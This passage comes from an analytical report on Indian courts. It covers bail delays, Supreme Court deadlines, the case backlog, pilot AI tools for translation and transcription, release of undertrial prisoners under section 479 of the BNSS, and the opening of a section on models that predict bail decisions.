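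High Courts took an average of 23 days to decide a bail case in ThePrint's figures, but the median was 56 days in Bombay, 61 in Orissa and 156 in Jammu and Kashmir. Prisoners spend that time in jail, on top of the weeks already spent applying to lower courts. Jharkhand's judges have dealt with the load by clearing bail cases in bulk before the Holi and Durga Puja holidays. Lawyers call this a "bail mela", or bail fair. The court decided 200 or more bail cases a day on at least 50 days between 2017 and 2019.

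### The Supreme Court's deadlines

In *Satender Kumar Antil v. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2022), the Supreme Court divided bail cases into four broad categories to make decisions more systematic, then monitored whether courts complied. *Undertrial Prisoner Release* (Mittal, 2026) reports that the Court was still issuing orders on undertrial prisoners in 2026, when it found that states were not following the procedure for a scheme to help poor prisoners.

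In September 2025, in *Anna Waman Bhalerao v. State of Maharashtra*, the Supreme Court told High Courts to decide bail applications within two months of filing. Some High Courts issued instructions within weeks or months. In October, Meghalaya High Court told judges in its *Order 14.10.2025* (2025) not to keep bail pleas pending for long. Delhi High Court, in its *Practice Direction*, directed the courts below it to decide applications "preferably" within the two-month limit. This probably changed little for Delhi's Sessions Courts, which in the 2017–2019 sample had already decided every theft application, and more than 99 per cent of rape applications, within 60 days.

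The worst delays were in the High Courts. Police in Haryana arrested Sunny Chauhan in August 2025, and his bail plea came before the Punjab and Haryana High Court on 8 December. The court adjourned it to 20 February 2026 and refused to bring the date forward because it had already turned down a co-accused. Chauhan went to the Supreme Court. In its order of 4 February, *Sunny Chauhan Versus State of Haryana* (2026), the judges said they were "extremely disappointed" and asked all the High Courts for their bail data. They noted that the Patna High Court did not list bail applications even for a first hearing "for months at a stretch".

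On 11 May the Supreme Court set out how High Courts should schedule bail cases. They should fix an outer time limit, list new applications on alternate days or within a week, and hear pending ones weekly or fortnightly. An application that the judge does not reach should return to the list automatically. The police must also file their status report before the first hearing, and governments should no longer get casual adjournments (Ojha, *SC Issues Sweeping Directions to Speed Up Bail Hearings in High Courts*, 2026). The Court wanted software to handle the listing (News On AIR, *Supreme Court suggests expeditious disposal of bail applications pending in HCs*, 2026), and rule-based software would be enough for that.

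It is unclear how binding these measures are. Ojha writes that the Court "directed" them, while News On AIR, the public broadcaster's news service, writes that the Court "suggested" them. In February, the Court had accepted that each High Court's Chief Justice has the exclusive power to decide how cases are listed.

Evidence of compliance is patchy. In August, in *Manish Kumar Versus State Of Rajasthan* (2026), a Rajasthan High Court judge cited the Sunny Chauhan case and addressed one cause of delay. Fetching the case diary, the investigators' running record, generally took 15 to 20 days. The judge told the government's lawyers to get a short factual report from the police instead, preferably within three to seven days, so that judges can decide petty cases on the report alone. The government's lawyer asked the judge not to make the report mandatory.

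*Patna High Court Disposes Of Over 17,000 Cases In A Month* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that the court had a clearance rate of 111.5 per cent between 13 July and 18 August. That figure covers all cases and only five weeks, so it may be a poor guide to bail. In Orissa, pending bail pleas rose by 10 per cent, from 6,005 in Orissa High Court's *Pendency Report as on 13-02-2026* (2026) to 6,606 at the end of July. Filings may have risen too, but the May directions had not yet reduced the queue there. *Supreme Court Seeks Data From Allahabad High Court On Pending Criminal Cases* (Shrivastava, 2026) reported in May that a separate Supreme Court bench had asked the Allahabad court for data on bail applications and undertrial detention.

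Some lawyers think the pressure for speed is causing refusals. Yogesh Soni of the Madhya Pradesh High Court Bar Association told ThePrint that judges there were rejecting many applications without proper consideration as they rushed to improve disposal figures. Soni gave no numbers, but judges do have an incentive to do this, because a refusal counts as a disposal just as a grant does. A court can therefore meet the two-month limit and raise its clearance rate while the people it turns down file new applications.

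## Which AI tools do the courts use, and can they shorten the queue?

Indian courts use AI mostly to translate judgments and transcribe speech. They are still testing most of the other tools the government describes. No controlled study seems to have shown that any of these tools makes Indian judges decide more cases. Researchers are preparing such a study, and a trial in Pakistan has had encouraging results.

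Officials describe nearly all of the courts' AI tools as pilots. Law Minister Meghwal told the Lok Sabha on 31 July 2026 that an AI research assistant and a dictation platform for judges were in pilot testing, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). A week later, the Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026) listed translation and courtroom transcription as pilots too, although tens of thousands of translated judgments were already online. Individual High Courts can go further on their own, and Kerala's has ordered its trial courts to record witness statements with an AI tool.

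### Translation

The Supreme Court translates judgments with SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software). Like other neural translation systems, it learns from texts paired with their translations, then produces a likely translation of a new text. It started in 2019 with nine Indian languages, according to *Predicting delays in Indian lower courts using AutoML and Decision Forests* (Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar, 2023). The Court's translation work now covers 18 languages. By March 2025 the Court had produced more than 83,000 translations, including 36,344 in Hindi and an average of about 2,700 in each of the other 17 languages. The Allahabad High Court had put 100,000 judgments online in Hindi by October 2026, according to *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (LiveLaw, 2026).

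Committees at the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee translation quality, according to the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026). Justice K. V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court has given an example of why this is needed. An AI tool translated "leave granted", which means that the Court is allowing an appeal to go ahead, as "chutti swikriti", roughly "holiday approved" (Thyagarajan and Joshi, in *'Leave granted' became 'Chutti swikriti'*). A litigant who reads only Hindi, the person the translation is for, might not spot the mistake that a lawyer would notice at once.

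Translating a judgment into a local language can't shorten the case, because the judge has already decided it. Translating trial records into English might help more. These records are often in the local language, while High Courts work largely in English, so an appeal can stall until someone translates the papers. The published translation counts cover judgments, not trial records.

### Research and long case files

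LegRAA, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant, is the research tool that Meghwal described as a pilot. It analyses the documents in a case, pulls out the legal references and organises the research material. The Press Information Bureau says LegRAA has no role in recommending outcomes. SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency, is similarly meant to find relevant precedents and set out the facts of a case. The Supreme Court launched it in 2021, but five years later it was still experimental and judges were not using it in their regular work.

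Researchers are also building tools that find passages instead of summarising them. *CourtNav* (2026) describes a system that splits a long PDF into passages and stores the position of each on the page. A judge makes a request aloud, and a speech model inside the court's own network transcribes it. The system then searches for matching passages, uses a language model to check whether they are relevant, and scrolls to them and highlights them on the screen. The judge reads the original words, so a wrong result should be easier to notice than a mistake in a summary.

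All of these tools need digital files. Courts have scanned more than 7.5 billion pages of old records, but by August 2026 the current phase of eCourts had equipped only 474 courts with the hardware to work without paper.

### Defects in new filings

Before a case reaches a judge, registry staff check that the petition follows the filing rules. If a page is missing or the format is wrong, the lawyer has to correct the petition and refile it. The Supreme Court and IIT Madras, an engineering university, have built a tool that reads scanned pages with optical character recognition and uses machine learning to flag likely defects. A registry officer still decides whether to accept the filing.

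The developers have given a prototype to 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, and are connecting it to the Court's e-filing and case management systems. Neither of the Press Information Bureau's 2026 accounts includes the number of defects the tool catches, its false alarm rate or the number of days it saves. Other courts would have to adopt the tool for it to affect the national queue.

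### Speech-to-text, and the Kerala experiment

The Supreme Court uses speech recognition to transcribe arguments before Constitution Benches, the larger benches that hear major constitutional questions. People check the transcripts before the Court publishes them. Digital Courts 2.1, the other system that Meghwal described as a pilot, has a voice-to-text tool (ASR-SHRUTI) and a translation tool (PANINI) for judges' dictation.

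Trial courts have more to gain, because they have to write down what every witness says. Judges in Kerala used to write these statements, called depositions, by hand or dictate them to a typist, according to Pratap's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*. ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing* describes a courtroom in coastal Andhra Pradesh where the lawyer and the witness wait for the stenographer to catch up.

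Adalat AI, an Indian nonprofit, makes a transcription tool for courts. Its founder, the lawyer Utkarsh Saxena, wanted to address the shortage of stenographers and tried the software with judges in Karnataka in January 2024, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Kerala's pilot began in a few Ernakulam courts in February 2025, Onmanorama (2025) reported. From 1 November that year, the Kerala High Court required trial courts across the state to use the tool for depositions. It released a Malayalam glossary of 6,375 legal terms the same day, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC launches Malayalam legal glossary, voice-to-text platform to record witness statements* (2025). In its AI policy, the court warns that "most AI tools produce erroneous, incomplete, or biased results" and tells judicial officers to verify every transcript, according to the news site BOOM.

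Bar & Bench's *Legal-tech nonprofit Adalat AI joins Y Combinator* reports Adalat AI's claim that more than 6,000 courtrooms in 11 states were using its technology by August 2026. That would be about a quarter of India's district court halls.

Arghya Bhattacharya, the organisation's co-founder, said in a talk recorded in Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025) that a judge who used to record three depositions a day could now record six to eight. He said cases would finish 30 to 50 per cent sooner if every judge used the tool. Stanford's summary says randomised trials have demonstrated the gain in productivity, but Bhattacharya described the trial as still under way. He also said, without giving a source, that 90 per cent of Indian courts have no stenographer.

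Speech recognition saves time only if correcting the transcript takes less work than typing it, as Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCRIBE*. They work at Adalat AI, and they argue that the usual measure, word error rate, is misleading. It gives a missing comma and a wrong legal term the same weight, although the term takes far longer to fix. It also penalises languages such as Malayalam, where speakers can correctly run two words together, by counting the joined form as an error. They propose reporting separate error rates for ordinary words, punctuation, numbers and specialist terms.

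Speech-recognition accuracy probably varies a good deal between languages. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested general-purpose systems on speech about farming. The best got 16 per cent of words wrong in Hindi, 33 per cent in Telugu and 35 per cent in Odia. A model trained on court recordings should do better on legal terms, but a judge in Odisha may still have more correcting to do than one in Uttar Pradesh.

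In December 2025 the government told Parliament that nobody had reported systemic bias or other problems during the pilots of the national tools, according to Tripurainfo's *AI Use in Courts Remains in Pilot Phase, No Formal Policy Yet*. This is weak reassurance without published error rates. That month Meghwal listed translation problems and the need to check AI output by hand among the main challenges (The Morung Express' *No formal policy for adopting AI tools in judicial processes yet*).

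### Chatbots and listing

The Press Information Bureau says that AI supports "intelligent scheduling" and that chatbots communicate with litigants, but it gives no results for either. Adalat AI has been developing a WhatsApp service that looks up a case and explains its status in the user's language. This could spare people wasted journeys. It might also reduce absences if it reminded witnesses of hearing dates, though nobody seems to have tested that in Indian courts.

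Listing, which means deciding which cases a judge hears on which day, may not need machine learning where the rules are fixed, as in the Supreme Court's 2026 directions on bail. A model would help if it could estimate how long each hearing will take, so that a court with time for 40 cases doesn't list 100.

### How much money goes to AI?

The current phase of eCourts has a budget of 72.1 billion rupees (7,210 crore), of which 535.7 million (53.57 crore) is for "Future Technological Advancement". That is 0.7 per cent of the total, or about 24,000 rupees for each of India's roughly 22,000 judges over the whole phase. Bar & Bench reported that this money has to cover AI, blockchain and other new technologies until 2027, so AI's share is probably smaller.

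The programme as a whole has spent slowly. It used about 18 billion rupees in its first two years, a quarter of its four-year budget, according to Rising Kashmir's *Digital Transformation in Judiciary* (2025). These figures exclude spending by states and donors. Bhattacharya said some states had begun to fund Adalat AI, which became a nonprofit mainly because courts had no budget for such technology.

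### Predicting how long a case will take

In 2023, Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar presented a machine learning model that estimates, on the day someone files a case, how long a lower court will take to decide it. They started with 4.2 million cases filed in 2010 and tracked until 2020, and kept 3.6 million after removing faulty records. They chose a single early year because a case filed in 2018, for example, would appear as decided by 2020 only if it had been quick.

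The inputs were facts available at filing, including the state, district and court, the judge's rank, the type of case, the law involved and the gender of the judge, lawyers and parties. The researchers trained the model on 80 per cent of the cases and kept the rest to test it.

Their first version sorted cases into five bands, from under a year to over ten years, and did poorly on all but two. It correctly identified 83 per cent of the cases that took less than a year, but only 27 per cent of those that took three to five. The results table shows that it placed 93 per cent of the cases lasting more than ten years in the five-to-ten-year band, although the paper's discussion says it did well on them.

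The researchers then tried an easier task, predicting whether a case would take more or less than three years. The best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it was right almost 82 per cent of the time. The median completed case took 31 months, so always predicting "less than three years" would have been right for more than half of the completed cases. The model is clearly better than that, but the researchers tested it on cases filed in the same year as the ones it was trained on, so its accuracy on cases filed today is unknown.

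In the five-band version, location accounted for almost half of the model's predictive power. Much of what the model had learned was which courts are slow. A lawyer might use that to advise a client, but it doesn't explain why those courts are slow.

The paper's introduction proposes using the names of judges, lawyers and parties, but the dataset contained no personal identifiers. Adding names would be risky because Indian surnames often suggest a person's religion or caste. If courts had been slower with cases from one community, a model could learn to predict long delays for that community, and a registry that planned around the forecasts might keep the delays going. Including judges' names could turn the model into a ranking of judges that ignores how hard their cases were.

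Gender already raises this problem, because the study found that cases involving women as parties, lawyers or judges were more likely to be slow. Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar call for more research and suggest that the courts may not accommodate women well enough. Women may also appear more often in the kinds of cases that take longer.

The researchers released their data and code, but the government's 2026 accounts of court AI do not list a tool for predicting delay. In 2023, the researchers also complained that work on court AI was overlooking the lower courts, where most cases are. The use of AI transcription in trial courts has partly addressed that complaint.

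### Forecasting when the High Courts will catch up

Predictions about the whole backlog have been unreliable. Verma and colleagues recount that in 2010 a judge estimated India would need 320 years to clear its cases, and that in 2011 the law minister promised to do it in five. In 2025 Bhattacharya still quoted a figure of about 300 years. At current rates the backlog would never clear, because courts receive more cases than they decide.

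Verma and colleagues tried to make a better estimate for the High Courts. They fitted a straight line to each court's pending cases between August 2017 and March 2020 and worked out how many cases a judge decides in a day, about six on average. They then assumed that governments would fill the vacant posts at a steady pace, and updated two quantities each year:

- pending cases = last year's pending cases + last year's growth
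- growth = last year's growth − (new judges × cases each judge decides in a year)

As judges fill the vacancies, the backlog grows more slowly, then shrinks, and eventually reaches zero. The High Courts would need an average of 25 years to clear their cases if filling the vacancies took ten years, or 35 if it took twenty. Individual courts ranged from 2 years in Tripura to between 102 and 150 in Himachal Pradesh. The Punjab and Haryana High Court would never clear its cases, so the averages presumably exclude it.

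Six years later, the forecast looks partly right. About 38 per cent of High Court posts were vacant during the study, and 26 per cent were vacant in November 2025. The twenty-year path would have left 27 per cent vacant by then. But the backlog has grown more slowly than a straight-line projection. At the 1,135 cases a day that Verma and colleagues measured, it would have risen from about 4.5 million to 7.1 million by July 2026. The actual count was 6.5 million, including perhaps 600,000 cases that a change in counting seems to have added. The measured rate may include old cases from High Courts that joined the NJDG during the study.

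The forecasts for single courts are even less reliable. The model's forecast for the Madras High Court was 83 to 113 years to clear its backlog, but over most of 2025 that court decided about 16,000 more cases than it received.

### Which delays could the tools reduce?

| Tool | Stage of the case | Delay it could reduce | Delay it would not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Filing | Correcting and refiling papers | Waiting for a first hearing |
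| Listing software | Between hearings | Overfull lists and forgotten cases | Too few judges |
| Chatbots | Between hearings | Absences by people unaware of the date | Lawyers' requests for more time |
| Speech-to-text | Evidence and orders | Handwriting and typing | Absent witnesses |
| LegRAA and file search | Hearing and judgment | Reading and research | Adjournments |
| Translation | Appeal | Waiting for translated records | Most delay in trial courts |

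Speech-to-text would help most while a court is recording evidence. DAKSH figures cited by Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar put 36 per cent of pending cases at that stage and 31 per cent at the "appearance" stage. The 36 per cent is a smaller share than Data For India's account of cases waiting for witnesses implies. Faster transcription does not bring in absent witnesses, but it may help when witnesses do turn up. If the court runs out of time before it reaches them, they have to come back another day, and some may not. There are no national figures on how often this happens.

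Doubling the speed of one task also falls far short of doubling a court's output. Suppose a judge spends a third of the day recording evidence, and the tool halves that time. This frees a sixth of the day, enough for about 20 per cent more work if witnesses and lawyers are ready to use it. To finish cases 30 to 50 per cent sooner, courts would also have to shorten the gaps between hearings, which make up most of the time a case takes.

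### What controlled trials have found

The best evidence would come from giving a tool to some courtrooms at random and comparing their disposals with those of the rest. Researchers have begun to do this with Adalat AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity* from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. After a pilot in Odisha with 80 randomly assigned courtrooms, they plan to evaluate the tool across an entire state and measure disposals, adjournments and the quality of judgments. J-PAL gives no results from the pilot.

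India has had one randomised trial of a related tool. *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India* (Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam, 2025) tested chatbots on an online platform for Lok Adalats, forums where parties settle disputes by agreement. The results don't show whether AI helps judges decide a greater number of contested cases.

The closest evidence on judges comes from Pakistan, whose courts share India's colonial legal roots. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot called JudgeGPT that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites them in its answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The chatbot and training in using it went to 1,197 judges, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

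Training greatly increased judges' use of the chatbot. Those with specific training sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 from those who took the general course. In a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20 per cent, courts also resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. The rate of appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the increase did not come from less careful decisions.

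The 6.3 per cent figure calls for caution. Pakistan publishes disposals by district, not by judge, so the researchers had to compare districts with more and fewer trained judges. The share of trained judges depended partly on enrolment, which was not random. The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, even though they prompted the chatbot only about five times a week. Perhaps their colleagues benefited too, or the true effect is smaller. The disposal data also cover only about nine months after training.

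### What would 5 or 10 per cent more disposals do?

If AI tools raised disposals in India by a similar amount, the backlog would barely shrink. The High Courts, which have the clearest data for a calculation, received 2,425,532 cases in 2024 and decided 2,297,017, according to the NJDG. The number of pending cases grew at about the same rate in the year to July 2026, so the 2024 figures are a reasonable guide. The table starts from the 6,467,391 cases pending in July 2026 and holds filings constant.

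| Rise in disposals | Cases decided a year | Yearly change in pendency | Years to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,297,017 | +128,515 | never |
| 5% | 2,411,868 | +13,664 | never |
| 10% | 2,526,719 | −101,187 | 64 |
| 20% | 2,756,420 | −330,888 | 20 |

The break-even point is a rise of 5.6 per cent. A smaller rise only slows the backlog's growth. Doubling the rise from 10 to 20 per cent cuts the time needed to clear the backlog by more than two-thirds.

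Zero pending cases is an unrealistic target anyway, because even if the High Courts took an average of one year to decide a case, about 2.4 million would be pending at any moment, equal to a year's filings. With 10 per cent more disposals, the courts would need 40 years to get down to that level, assuming filings stop growing. If filings rose by 1 per cent a year, they would overtake the higher rate of disposals in a little over four years.

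The district courts matter more, but their numbers are less certain. Their backlog grew by 3.25 million cases in the year to July 2026, so the Press Information Bureau can't be right that Indian courts have decided more cases than they received each year since 2014. A 10 per cent rise in disposals would stop that growth only if the district courts were already deciding 32.5 million cases a year, and a 5 per cent rise only if they were deciding 65 million. They decided about 19 million in 2016. At that rate they would need a 17 per cent rise to stop the backlog growing, though the figure is probably lower now because disposals have grown since then.

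## What can software do for undertrial prisoners without predicting behaviour?

Software can find two groups of undertrial prisoners just by comparing dates and records, without predicting anyone's behaviour. The first group has spent long enough in jail to qualify for release under section 479 of the BNSS, India's criminal procedure code. The second already has a bail order but is still in jail. So far, these searches have led to the release of few of India's undertrial prisoners, who numbered 371,440 at the end of 2024.

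### Section 479, with dates

The threshold is half the maximum sentence, or one-third for someone with no earlier conviction. The rule excludes offences that can carry death or life imprisonment. Delay caused by the accused does not count towards the threshold, according to the legal database Indian Kanoon's copy of the section, *Section 479 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023).

Suppose a man enters jail on 10 January 2025, accused of theft, which carries up to three years in prison. When he qualifies for release on bail depends on his record and any other charges against him.

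| His situation | Date he qualifies |
|---|---|
| No earlier conviction | 10 January 2026 |
| No earlier conviction, but he delayed the case by 30 days | 9 February 2026 |
| An earlier conviction | 10 July 2026 |
| Also accused of threatening the owner | None; he must leave by 10 January 2028 |

The last row follows from a bar on releasing anyone who faces more than one offence or case. The man can still ask for ordinary bail at any time, but a minor extra charge has postponed his guaranteed release by two years, until he has been detained for the full three.

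The older code had no such bar and set the threshold at half the maximum sentence for everyone. The BNSS therefore helps first-time offenders facing a single charge but takes a benefit away from people facing several. *When Exceptions Swallow The Rule* (Yadav, 2025) argues that the second group is much larger, because Indian police reports usually list several offences. It gives the example of a theft suspect whom the police also accuse of intimidation or trespass. Yadav gives no figures, but the argument is plausible. The Wire's *How Long Is Too Long* also concludes that section 479 is more restrictive than the rule it replaced.

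Lawyers also disagree about how firm the one-third rule is. In a bail case on Indian Kanoon, the accused had served two years on a charge with a three-year maximum, and the defence lawyer argued that a judge's power to extend detention past the halfway point never applies to first-time offenders. The wording supports this argument between one-third and one-half of the sentence, because the power only covers detention "longer than one-half", but it is less clear after that.

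### From a list to a court order

Most of this work is arithmetic that a computer can do every night. The government's National Informatics Centre built e-Prisons, the software that jails use to keep their records. It lists each prisoner's alleged offences, the maximum sentence, and the date on which the prisoner reaches one-half or one-third of that sentence, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Implementation of the provisions of Section 479* (2024).

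People have to do the rest, starting with the jail superintendent, who must apply to the court. Each district has an Undertrial Review Committee, headed by the district's senior judge, which works with the jails to identify prisoners who qualify. Legal aid lawyers and volunteers help keep the information current, and a judge decides each application.

In August 2024, in a prison conditions case dating from 2013, the Supreme Court told superintendents to start applying for bail for everyone who qualified, including people arrested before the BNSS took effect. The Home Ministry then ran a campaign that ended on Constitution Day, 26 November. ETV Bharat's *West Bengal, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh Release Maximum Undertrial Prisoners* (2025) reported that by then officials had identified 951 eligible prisoners and courts had granted bail to 334 of them. West Bengal released the most, with 98.

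In 2024, officials found 968 undertrial prisoners eligible under section 479 or its predecessor, 17 more than in the campaign. The annual statistics and the campaign may count people differently, so the number found outside the campaign may not be 17. Of the 968, 627 were released, nearly twice the 334 who had been granted bail by 26 November, according to Daily Excelsior. About 1.5 million undertrial prisoners left jail on bail that year.

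### Why the lists are so short

Nearly 30,000 undertrial prisoners had been in jail for more than three years at the end of 2024. After three years, a first-time offender on a single charge qualifies if the maximum sentence is nine years or less, and a repeat offender qualifies if it is six years or less. So either most of these prisoners faced heavier or multiple charges, or the lists missed many of them. Nobody seems to have published figures that show which.

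The Supreme Court suspected that the lists of eligible prisoners were wrong. Only 19 of the 36 states and union territories had reported to it by October 2024, and Andhra Pradesh said it had no eligible prisoners. *In Re-Inhuman Conditions in 1382 Prisons* (Supreme Court of India, 2024) describes the identification of prisoners as "somewhat, deficient" and tells states to close any loopholes. It also notes that some states had identified people and prepared applications but had not obtained release orders or explained why.

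A prisoner may enter jail accused of an offence that carries a life sentence, and the court may later frame a lesser charge. If nobody updates the jail's record, the software will wrongly go on excluding that person. The judges warned about this in their November 2024 order, according to LawWeb's *Supreme Court* (2026), a copy of the order on a legal blog. They also asked superintendents to personally look for eligible women.

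Vague instructions can cause the same error. In a letter reproduced in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Implementation of the provisions of Section 479* (2025), officials told states to leave out serious crimes that can carry death or life imprisonment. Their examples included the drugs law and the law on sexual offences against children. But some offences under those laws carry much shorter sentences. The accused in the Indian Kanoon case was charged under the law on children and faced a maximum of three years. A jail that excluded everyone charged under that law would miss such people, so the software needs the exact section of each charge.

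To apply the rule correctly, the program also needs facts from outside the jail's own records, including earlier convictions, cases in other districts, and any delay that the accused caused. *Regarding Integration of CIS with e-Prison Module and Tagging of UTP IDs*, a circular from the Office of the Principal District & Sessions Judge, Delhi, describes a partial fix. It explains that the courts' case software can now exchange data with e-Prisons. The link works only for cases tagged with the prisoner's ID, and the circular passes on a Supreme Court direction that criminal courts tag each case.

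After that, the superintendent may not apply or the judge may refuse, and better data would not fix either failure. Of the 968 people found eligible in 2024, 341 were not released that year, and a minister told Parliament that the states had reported no specific reasons. Since January 2025 the Home Ministry has asked every state for a monthly table of prisoners who reached the threshold, applications made and people released. Publishing these figures for each state would show whether the process fails before the application or in court.

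Officials can also do this work without a computer. Surendra Mohan Sharma, the retired Rajasthan judge, told 101Reporters that he used to visit the jails in Bharatpur and Karauli and release, on their own bonds, people held for a long time in petty cases.

The government has extended the same approach to convicts. NIC built an automated system to handle the early release of people serving life sentences after the Supreme Court asked for one, according to the Court's *Surendra @ Sunda versus The State of Uttar Pradesh* (2026).

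### In jail with a bail order

After a judge grants bail, the prisoner usually still has to provide a bond and a surety. Many know nobody who can stand surety for them. In 2021 the Supreme Court opened a case on its own initiative, *In Re Policy Strategy for Grant of Bail*, which is still running.

By January 2023 the National Legal Services Authority, the government's legal aid body, had counted 5,000 undertrial prisoners who were in jail despite being granted bail. It had arranged legal help for 2,357 of them, and 1,417 had been released, according to the Supreme Court of India's *In Re Policy Strategy for Grant of Bail* (2023).

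Some prisoners who had been granted bail were still in jail because they were poor. Others faced several cases and did not want to give bail in one until they had been granted it in all of them. While they wait, each day in jail counts towards a possible sentence in every case. A program that compares bail dates with release dates would flag both groups, and someone would have to ask each prisoner why they were still in jail.

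The Court's 2023 directions combine software with this kind of follow-up:

- The court that grants bail must email the order to the prisoner, through the jail superintendent, on the same day or the next. The jail enters the date in e-Prisons.
- If the prisoner is still there after seven days, the superintendent must tell the district legal services authority, which can send a volunteer or lawyer to help. The Court also asked NIC to make e-Prisons send this alert automatically.
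- If nobody has provided the bail bond within a month, the court should consider relaxing the conditions without waiting for an application.

The legal services authority can also report on the prisoner's finances and ask the judge for easier terms. Judges may grant temporary bail so that the prisoner can arrange a surety. The Court suggested that judges stop insisting on a local surety, which a migrant worker may be unable to find. A later direction, quoted by the Uttarakhand High Court, requires states to follow a set procedure when no relative or friend comes forward.

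In November 2026, almost four years after those directions, Uttar Pradesh told the Supreme Court that it had found 264 such prisoners in 20 of its 75 districts. It had released 158 and had not decided what to do about the other 106. The judges extended the search to all 75 districts and asked trial courts to modify bail conditions where necessary, IANS reported. They also said that legal services authorities must help prisoners who have private lawyers, because "the onus lies on the state" to get these people out. The next hearing is on 20 January 2027. If the other 55 districts are similar, the statewide total would be about 990, though the first 20 may not be typical.

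The central government's Support to Poor Prisoners scheme, set up in 2023, provides money for some prisoners who cannot afford bail, but a district committee must approve each case. In August 2026 the Supreme Court heard that many committees were not meeting regularly. According to Mittal, some cases were stuck because the legal services authority had not sent a report on the prisoner's finances. A program can produce a list of prisoners' names in seconds, but these delays happen after that step.

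### Sending bail orders electronically

Some prisoners who have been granted bail stay in jail because the order has not arrived or nobody has acted on it. In May 2026, the Supreme Court made fast delivery binding on every High Court. Under Chief Justice Kant's (2026) rules in *Pila Pahan @ Peela Pahan and others versus State of Jharkhand*, a High Court that grants regular bail should send the order to the jail and the trial court on the day it announces the decision. The prisoner must go free that day or the next, and the trial court must report back. Delhi High Court's *Circular No. 195* (2026) put these rules into effect in September.

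The rules make an exception for people who are wanted in another case or have not yet met their bail conditions. Electronic delivery therefore speeds up release for people who can already provide a surety, and does little for the 106 in Uttar Pradesh.

Two recent cases from Uttar Pradesh show how serious the remaining delays can be. In September 2026 the Allahabad High Court asked the head of the state's prisons to explain why a man had died in Bijnor jail two days after getting bail (Upadhyay, 2026, *Man Dies In Bijnor Jail Two Days After HC Grants Him Bail*). In November the Supreme Court asked the state why it should not compensate a man it had held for a month and a half after his bail order (Mittal, 2026, *'Disturbing' : Supreme Court Rebukes UP Govt For Detaining Man For 1.5 Months*). A seven-day alert should have caught the second case, if the jail had entered the date and someone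 had responded.

No alert would have helped in another case. In December the Supreme Court suspended a man's sentence even though he had not appealed. He had stayed in jail despite two bail orders and had then been convicted (Bakshi 2026, *In Extraordinary Move, Supreme Court Suspends Sentence Man Despite No Appeal*). According to Choudhury (*Supreme Court suspends trial court sentence even without appeal*), lawyers in Baghpat had refused to represent him because the victim's father was a government lawyer there.

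### How these tools differ from a predictive model

The table compares the two searches with a risk score for bail.

| | Section 479 list | Alert after a bail order | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Charges, time in jail, convictions, other cases | Dates of bail and release | Records of what many released people did |
| Can the prisoner check it? | Yes, with the case papers and a calendar | Yes, with the bail order | Only the facts entered, not whether the estimate is right |
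| Cost of a mistake | A missed release or a wasted application | Late help or a needless visit | Jail for someone who would have returned, or release of someone who flees |
| Whom it cannot help | People facing a possible life sentence or several charges | People without a bail order | People who have bail but no surety |

The biggest difference is whether a mistake can be corrected. If the section 479 list gives the wrong date, a lawyer can point to the wrong entry and the court can correct it. But if a risk score wrongly labels someone dangerous and the judge refuses bail, that person never gets the chance to show that the score was wrong. Some risk scores are simple checklists, so a prisoner could check that the points were added correctly, but not that the prediction was right.

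Rule-based software can still fail without anyone noticing. A prisoner whose name is missing from the list is not told, and may not know that the rule exists. Jails could reduce this risk by giving every prisoner a printed copy of their charges and qualifying date. The Draft Regulations, the Supreme Court's proposed AI rules, include a ban on assessing bail eligibility, but it is unclear whether the ban would cover rule-based software.

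The main limit of both tools is that they help few people. Most undertrial prisoners have no bail order and either have not passed the section 479 threshold or can't benefit from it because of the charges against them. Their release before trial is at a judge's discretion, and researchers have tried to predict how judges will decide.

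## Can a model predict bail decisions, and what would its prediction mean?

Researchers have built models that match Indian judges' bail decisions about four times in five. A program that always answered "granted" would also be right most of the time, because judges granted bail in roughly 62 to 75 per cent of the cases in the same datasets. The models predict what a judge will decide, not whether an accused person would flee or reoffend, and neither of the two main Indian datasets systematically records whether anyone did.

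### How to build a bail predictor

*IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest Indian example, the Indian Bail Prediction System. The team, mostly from IIT Kanpur, an engineering university, began with DAKSH's list of about 928,000 High Court bail cases. They chose five courts (Allahabad, Bombay, Chhattisgarh, Jharkhand and Kerala) and downloaded 208,983 judgments from the eCourts portal.

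They then had to separate the outcome of each case from the facts, so that the model could not simply read the answer. Judgments have no standard format, and older programs for tagging legal text did badly on short bail orders. The researchers therefore gave each judgment to Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, along with one worked example and a form to fill in. The form asked for:

- the type of application, and whether the applicant was withdrawing it
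- the accused person's age, health and criminal record
- the statutes and precedents in the judgment
- what allegedly happened, and the arguments for and against bail

Separate fields held the outcome, any bail conditions, the judge's reasons, and the dates of arrest and judgment. The researchers discarded judgments that lacked essentials such as the incident, the statutes or the reasons, which left 150,430. Of these, only 34 per cent gave a usable age and only 29 per cent gave an arrest date.

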